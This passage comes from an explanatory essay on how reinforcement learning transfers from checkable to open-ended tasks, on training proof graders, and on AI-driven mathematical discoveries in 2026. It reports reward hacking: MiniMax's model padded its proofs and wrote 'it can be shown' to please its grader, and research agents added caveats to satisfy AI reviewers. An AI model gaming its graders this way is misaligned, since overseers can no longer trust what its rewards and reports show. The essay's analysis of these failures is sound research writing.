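- **No cheap check.** No program can mark the plan, and an expert would need hours to assess it properly.
- **Late results.** It takes months of work to find out whether the plan was any good, and even then a failure may be bad luck.

Many tasks have only one or two of these features:

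| Task | Agreed end state? | Cheap check? | Early result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game of Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A proof in ordinary language | Yes | No, an expert has to read it | Yes |
| A reply to a chat request | No | Only of whether readers like it | Yes |
| A research plan | No | No | No |

### From mathematics to conversation

Models trained with a checker usually practise on mathematics, and those trained with a reward model on chat requests, so simply comparing them can't show whether the problems or the reward made the difference. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts, always with the same PPO settings. The checker scored only the final answer, while the reward model scored the whole response without being given the correct answer.

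| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many subjects, checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Questions from many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

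The chat score is the length-adjusted share of comparisons in which another language model rated the trained model's reply above a reference reply.

Training on mathematics with a checker clearly carried over to other tasks. It raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems contained almost no programming, and also raised the chat score. But training on chat requests raised the chat score more than twice as much and did nearly as well in mathematics. More checkable questions didn't close the gap in chat. General-Reasoner-4B learned from 46 times as many and scored 30.3 percent.

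The chat-trained model had an advantage because its reward and its test both depended on how highly a model rated its responses. When Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 percent, and the score of the model trained on mathematics with a checker fell from 29.9 to 8.9 percent. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the judge.

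The order of training also affected the scores. Adding a round of mathematics training after the chat training lowered the chat score from 61.2 to 52.2 percent. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave the best MATH-500 score of all the 4-billion-parameter runs, 83.2 percent, with a chat score of 48.8 percent.

Chat is only slightly closer to open-ended work than checkable tasks are. A judge who reads the scientist's plan as a chat reply can tell whether it is clear and complete, but nobody carries out the project to see whether the plan works.

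Most other measurements compare one checkable task with another, as when SPIRAL's training on small games raised scores in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues found that their mathematics training also moved Qwen3's and Gemma 3's scores in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics, and that adding programming problems didn't help Qwen on every task. *ROSS* (2026) describes retraining a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own earlier attempts at mathematics. The model's score for using software tools over several turns rose slightly, from 44.1 to 45.6 percent.

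Training on open-ended tasks seems to do little harm to performance on checkable ones. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) reports that a model kept its scores on five other benchmarks, including contest mathematics, after reinforcement learning in an environment built for open-ended tasks.

### Six days on a research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a task much closer to the scientist's project. They gave the main question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

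The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents were weak in planning and judgment. They proposed directions similar to those the original authors had taken, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

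The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. A weak study can still become a finished paper this way, but a prover working in Lean has to repair a failed proof before Lean will accept it.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first harness wasn't the only cause. Developers have released stronger models since. The experiment can't measure transfer directly, because it didn't include a version of the model trained without checkable tasks.

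METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern inside AI companies. According to its *june 2026 progress report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks and whose progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

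### Grading against written criteria

If skill at checkable tasks carries over only in part, developers can try to extend the reward itself. One way is to write down what a good answer should contain and have a language model mark each attempt against the list. For the research plan, the list might be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States a question that an experiment could settle | 3 |
| Tests a simpler explanation as well | 3 |
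| Fits the budget | 2 |
| Says what result would end the project early | 2 |

A plan that meets every criterion except the second earns 7 points out of 10, or a reward of 0.7. GRPO can then compare several plans for the same project. The grader takes seconds to check a plan against the list. However, the reward doesn't depend on the project's results, and a plan can match the list and still be a bad idea.

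The Chinese company MiniMax tried a single grader of this kind on mathematical proofs while developing its M2 model. Rewards appeared to keep improving, so MiniMax compared them with an independent grader's marks. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that the share of proofs marked high in training but low by the independent grader had risen from about 2.9 to 8.0 percent.

The model had learned which features its grader rewarded. Its proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, which made them more likely to mention something on the list. Between 70 and 80 percent came to use headings such as "Step 1" or "Verification". At difficult points, the model wrote phrases such as "it can be shown" instead of an argument. MiniMax describes this as a slow drift in style, which testing the grader before training wouldn't have revealed.

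### Training a grader for proofs

Proofs in ordinary language are a useful halfway case. Mathematicians agree on what a complete proof is, but an answer matcher can't mark one, and translating it into Lean is difficult. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in late 2025, learned from a grader trained for the purpose. MiniMax calls it the first open-source model to reach gold-medal level and sums up its method as "self-verify plus meta-verify". In outline, it works like this:

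1. DeepSeek trains a grader on proofs that human experts have marked. The grader lists a proof's faults and then gives it a score.
2. A grader could reach the right score by inventing faults, so a second grader checks whether the faults are real. The first grader's reward depends on this check as well as on the score.
3. The trained grader then supplies the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also has to assess its own work, and it does better by admitting a fault than by claiming that a faulty proof is correct.
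4. As the proofs become harder to mark, DeepSeek runs the graders many times on each one and uses the results to train the grader further.

MiniMax took a different route for its next model, M3, because its own models weren't yet good enough at marking proofs. It used leading models from outside the company and designed the process to avoid rewarding wrong proofs, even at the cost of rejecting more right ones:

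1. Simple rules give zero to proofs that are much too long or that include stray working.
2. A model rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format, so that style earns less.
3. Three graders, built from two different models, mark the proof from 0 to 1. Some use written criteria, and others have to look for errors without them.
4. The lowest of the three marks becomes the reward. If the marks for a group of proofs are too close together, MiniMax discards the whole group, since the differences are probably noise.

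Suppose that each of three graders accepts 10 percent of wrong proofs and rejects 10 percent of right ones, and that their mistakes are independent. All three will accept a wrong proof only 0.1 percent of the time, but at least one will reject a right proof 27 percent of the time. If the graders tend to miss the same errors, all three will accept wrong proofs more often.

This stage also left MiniMax with a large collection of faulty proofs and descriptions of their faults, which it used to train one model to find errors and another to repair them. The error-finder gets 70 percent of its reward for naming the right errors and 30 percent for the overall verdict, so it can't earn most of the reward by guessing the verdict. MiniMax then combined the abilities of all three models in M3.

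MaxProof is the search M3 uses on a new problem. In a typical run, M3 writes 32 proofs and marks each one four times. It then picks four promising but different proofs and makes two new versions of each, one with local repairs and one rewritten from a new direction. It can read short summaries of how the other attempts failed as it writes these versions. The search repeats this for up to ten rounds, for a maximum of 112 proofs and about 450 markings. It stops early only when at least two proofs have passed all four markings, since a single perfect proof might be the grader's mistake. The best candidates then go into a knockout tournament, with three votes on each pair.

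With MaxProof, M3 passed the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The search uses a learned estimate of quality to choose which attempts to pursue, as AlphaGo's did. But it also has to rely on that estimate to determine when a problem is solved, which AlphaGo did not.

### When the grader is the weaker model

MiniMax could use other companies' models as graders because they were better than its own. The company with the best model can't do this, and its grader may miss new mistakes that its model can make. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a judge that caught most of a weak model's wrong answers but few of a strong model's. Training against such a judge rewards convincing errors, and as the model gets better at making them, the reward becomes a less reliable measure of correctness.

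A weaker grader can still be useful where finding a fault is easier than avoiding one. One false step invalidates a proof, and the grader can check for it many times. If it detects a particular gap in 30 percent of its readings, at least one of eight independent readings will detect it about 94 percent of the time. But more readings won't help if the step is beyond the grader's ability to check.

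The scientist's plan offers less of this advantage. Its worst fault may be that the effect it sets out to explain disappears in a larger sample, which rereading the plan won't reveal. Models are also worse at judging work that relies on argument instead of proof. In METR's tests, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the two rejected papers. They still expect capabilities overall to keep improving quickly.

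In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explain why the gap would matter even if agents became extremely fast at everything checkable. If engineering is half of a research project and agents do it a hundred times faster, the whole project still takes 50.5 percent of the original time, so it goes only about twice as fast. They accept that rapid progress on narrow goals, such as making AI systems more efficient, will continue, but doubt it will lead to explosive progress in AI research as a whole.

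The two rejections are good evidence of a gap, but showing that it is growing would require results from several generations of models. The gap also isn't always between checkable and open-ended work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Developers can test and time such code, so the lack of a checker is unlikely to fully explain the failures.

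One reason people expect the gap to close is that more tasks will become checkable. Proofs in ordinary language support this, since developers found a way to reward them within about a year of the first reasoning models. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment are also encouraging, because a reviewer that can identify a study's faults could in principle help train a model to avoid them. But the reviewers never accepted a draft in dozens of rounds, so a reward based only on acceptance would have given every attempt zero. A useful reward would have to be higher for slightly better studies than for bad ones.

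Chen and colleagues identify a limit to this approach in their survey. They divide the choice of a research direction into two problems, first deciding what deserves to be evaluated and then judging whether a direction has worked. Better graders might solve the second, which is a problem of verification. But a grader that marked the scientist's plan for studying differences between languages would take the question as given.

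The other reason is that transfer may increase as models grow. Deep Research, Noam Brown's example, already does useful work that is hard to verify. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

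There is much less controlled evidence about scale. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, mathematics training with a checker raised the chat score by 25.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and by 21.4 for the 8-billion-parameter one, so the larger model didn't benefit more. Both models are far smaller than those OpenAI uses, and the score measures chat rather than research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research test regularly with newer models, which would provide the comparison across generations needed to test their claim.

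## Do the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show an AlphaGo-style breakthrough?

Nobody outside the leading AI companies can run such experiments on the strongest language models, so the best public evidence of what those models can discover is the proofs they have already produced, beginning with those for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model worked on the olympiad's six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours, the same time the students had. It had no internet access or mathematical software, and it wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Scientific American reports that three former medallists graded the proofs. The model solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. Google DeepMind's model got the same score, and only 26 of the 630 contestants did better.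 A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems into Lean and had spent up to three days on some of them.

OpenAI's researchers presented their model's IMO gold medal result as a success for general training methods. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the same reinforcement learning system helped to train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for nearly ten hours. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one participant objected that OpenAI had awarded itself the medal. The same participant disputed that proofs are a good example of a task that is hard to verify,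 which bears on the claim about general methods.

In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three researchers describe a small core team's two-month final effort, which built on OpenAI's existing systems. They say that on the hardest problem the model responded that it had no answer instead of producing a plausible but wrong proof. OpenAI did not disclose the model's design, its training data or the cost of each solution.

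### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

In 1946, Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points marked on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can't grow much faster than the number of points. The known arrangements with the most such pairs came from square grids. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of arrangements that weren't square grids. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, had named this problem five weeks earlier as one that had resisted intensive study.

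By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point according to formulas such as *x* + *y*². A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

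More results followed within weeks. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists two further conjectures resolved in late July, one of them 153 years old. On August 1, OpenAI published ten results. The company estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

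OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released in September, presents a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million each. OpenAI had set agents to work on all the open prize problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's report that the agents solved this one in about 88 hours and that writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17.

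The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63 percent of the problems and solve special cases of another 27 percent. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, it is NP-hard to guarantee even slightly better answers than the standard method does.

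Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Under the hypothesis, the exponent in every algorithm's worst-case running time must grow in proportion to *n*, but the new algorithms' exponents grow more slowly. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input.

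On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. The hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, lie on a single line. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) quotes the announcement, which describes a proof discovered "working with Claude". Unlike the 3-SAT algorithm, the proof came from a collaboration between a person and a model.

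djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The record for a whole year had been four.

### Proofs that people were unlikely to find

To resemble AlphaGo's move 37, a proof has to be both good and unlikely to come from a person. A Lean check is stronger evidence that a proof is good than a win is that a move was good. It is harder to show that a person was unlikely to produce the proof. AlphaGo's imitation policy predicted what Go players would do, but nobody has a network that predicts what mathematicians will try, so the evidence has to come from what experts expected.

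Some of the results contradicted those expectations. In 2007, Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult the right source of yes-or-no answers. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI's positive answer is the opposite of what most researchers expected. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is similar, since many results in computer science had assumed the hypothesis was true. Few people look hard for an algorithm that they think can't exist. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement, so the result was within human ability once people knew it was true.

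The Unique Games proof went in the direction specialists had hoped, but by a strange route. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, told her husband, Aaronson, that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of storing information with redundancy). Proofs in this area usually rely on a few familiar codes, and she called this one "alien craziness". She still suspects that a proof using a more natural code exists. She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, so some of the strangeness may come from bad writing.

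Checking the Jacobian counterexample means confirming that the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone can do this quickly, but that brute force was very unlikely to have found the counterexample. Something must have directed the search towards promising maps, much as AlphaGo's policy directed its search towards promising moves.

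Counterexamples are a minority of AI's results, which is evidence against the idea that AI is mainly good at trying many constructions until one breaks a conjecture. Counterexamples settled 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, or 21 percent. In djbinder's wider count of the 300 most-mentioned problems, they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

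Other results look less like move 37 because their main ideas came from people. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favorite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems he considers as far apart as possible. Sauer was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative, but he already knew the trick and was surprised by where it appeared.

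OpenAI's October result on the zeta function also combined existing ideas. The zeros still in question lie in a strip one unit wide. The proof excluded an eighth of the strip on each side, where earlier work had excluded only a narrowing sliver. For primes below 10²⁴, this limits the error in the predicted count to very roughly 10²¹, while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹². Leech and colleagues say that, apart from a new sieve, the paper combines two existing methods of comparison. But the number theorist Frank Calegari said that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis, and Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had considered it science fiction.

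The elliptic-curve records of 2026 resemble AlphaGo's move 37 even less. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank is, roughly, the number of independent fractional solutions from which all the others can be built. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. These are real advances, but the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains.

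A few of the discoveries resemble move 37, and the 3-SAT algorithm and the Unique Games code are the best candidates. Many of the others seem to come from applying known methods where the methods' inventors hadn't thought to try them. AlphaGo couldn't carry methods between fields like this, because it played only one game. A language model has been trained on text about both of Sauer's distant problems, while few mathematicians could be expert in both.

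DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, deny that such a collection adds to mathematical knowledge. They argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it, and that hundreds of unreadable papers will use up the attention this requires. Their objection is mainly about understanding, and it identifies a real difference between mathematics and Go, because mathematicians want a proof to explain something, whereas a Go move only has to help win the game.

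Correctness is a smaller problem. When Leech and colleagues examined the October release, 42 percent of the problems had complete Lean proofs. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs. Chen and colleagues later found that all but 22 of the 121 problems in theoretical computer science had full Lean verification. Their own system completed three of the remaining 22, one of which required about a hundred intermediate claims.

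### What the companies disclose

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes how the model was used but not how it was trained. The company released ten summaries of the model's reasoning and reported that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that that much thinking would cost $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

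The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) also reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on about 9 percent of them. That is a very high rate for open research problems, but the published papers cover only the successes. The result on the zeta function didn't come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computation than the others.

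None of this suggests that OpenAI needed an AlphaGo-style search program around its model for most of the results. Three hours of reasoning gives the model plenty of time to try approaches and abandon them in its chain of thought. h1 had already shown that a plain loop could settle some open problems in Lean.

Tools can also account for part of a result. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes an agent built on GPT-5.4 with a search engine for about 13.6 million mathematical statements. The agent solved an algebra problem that had been open since 2014, using a key theorem that the search engine found in an older paper. On another research problem, the agent found a proof, while GPT-5.5 Pro, a newer model with its own tools, produced a completely wrong one. This is only one comparison, but the agent's advantage can't have come from a newer model.

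The Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence of independent discovery than the other results, because OpenAI may have trained its model on drafts from an earlier attempt. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem with Alpöge for almost a year and had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI began its own attempt after hearing rumors of a solution. In the statement Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer, though the company told him that the model had not looked up user data. Nothing shows that the drafts reached the model.

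### Better pretraining as a rival explanation

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that the main cause of the discoveries is pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many methods used to build AI systems, which would include reinforcement learning, are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. AlphaZero's reinforcement learning did not work this way, because AlphaZero had no pretraining.

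Pachocki measures pretraining by log-perplexity, which shows how badly a base model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next and calculates the negative logarithm. The average over all tokens is the log-perplexity, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to these probabilities:

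| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

These small differences compound over a long text. Across 100 tokens, a fall of 0.15 per token makes the correct text e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times more likely. If proofs behaved like code in this respect, better pretraining could turn a proof that a model would never write into one it writes often enough for reinforcement learning to reward.

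The timing also fits. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years. The unit distance result came three months after the change, and most of the other results came later in the year. Raschka (2026), who interpreted the same data independently in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the data as rare confirmation from a closed lab that pretraining is still improving.

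This evidence is limited to 13 models from one company, and it measures prediction of code, not proofs. Other things changed in the same months, and a base model's score doesn't measure how much later training added. The mathematical discoveries began at a score of 0.76, but that is a correlation, and the model that produced them was presumably not just a base model.

### What reinforcement learning can take credit for

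The speedup in pretraining can't explain the olympiad medals of July 2025, which came seven months earlier. OpenAI's researchers credit general reinforcement learning methods, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides independent support, since it made large gains on competition problems while its base model stayed the same. It is therefore reasonable to give training on verifiable rewards much of the credit for bringing language models to olympiad level.

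Reinforcement learning was very probably necessary for the discoveries of 2026, since it teaches models to reason at length. But pretraining had just improved sharply, and nothing the companies have published separates the contributions of the two. Separating them would take something like applying the same reinforcement learning to an older base model and then testing it on the same 4,000 problems.

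Even that comparison might not separate the contributions of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Suppose an older model would write a certain proof once in a billion attempts. Better pretraining raises this to once in a thousand, and reinforcement learning then raises it to once in two. Reinforcement learning would have had no successes to build on without the better pretraining, and the pretrained model alone would almost certainly have failed in a single three-hour attempt.

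The public evidence doesn't show whether any of these discoveries came from the two most important parts of AlphaZero's method, training on search results and training against an equal opponent. OpenAI or Anthropic might use both in training, or might use only a much larger version of GRPO, and we couldn't tell which from the finished proofs.
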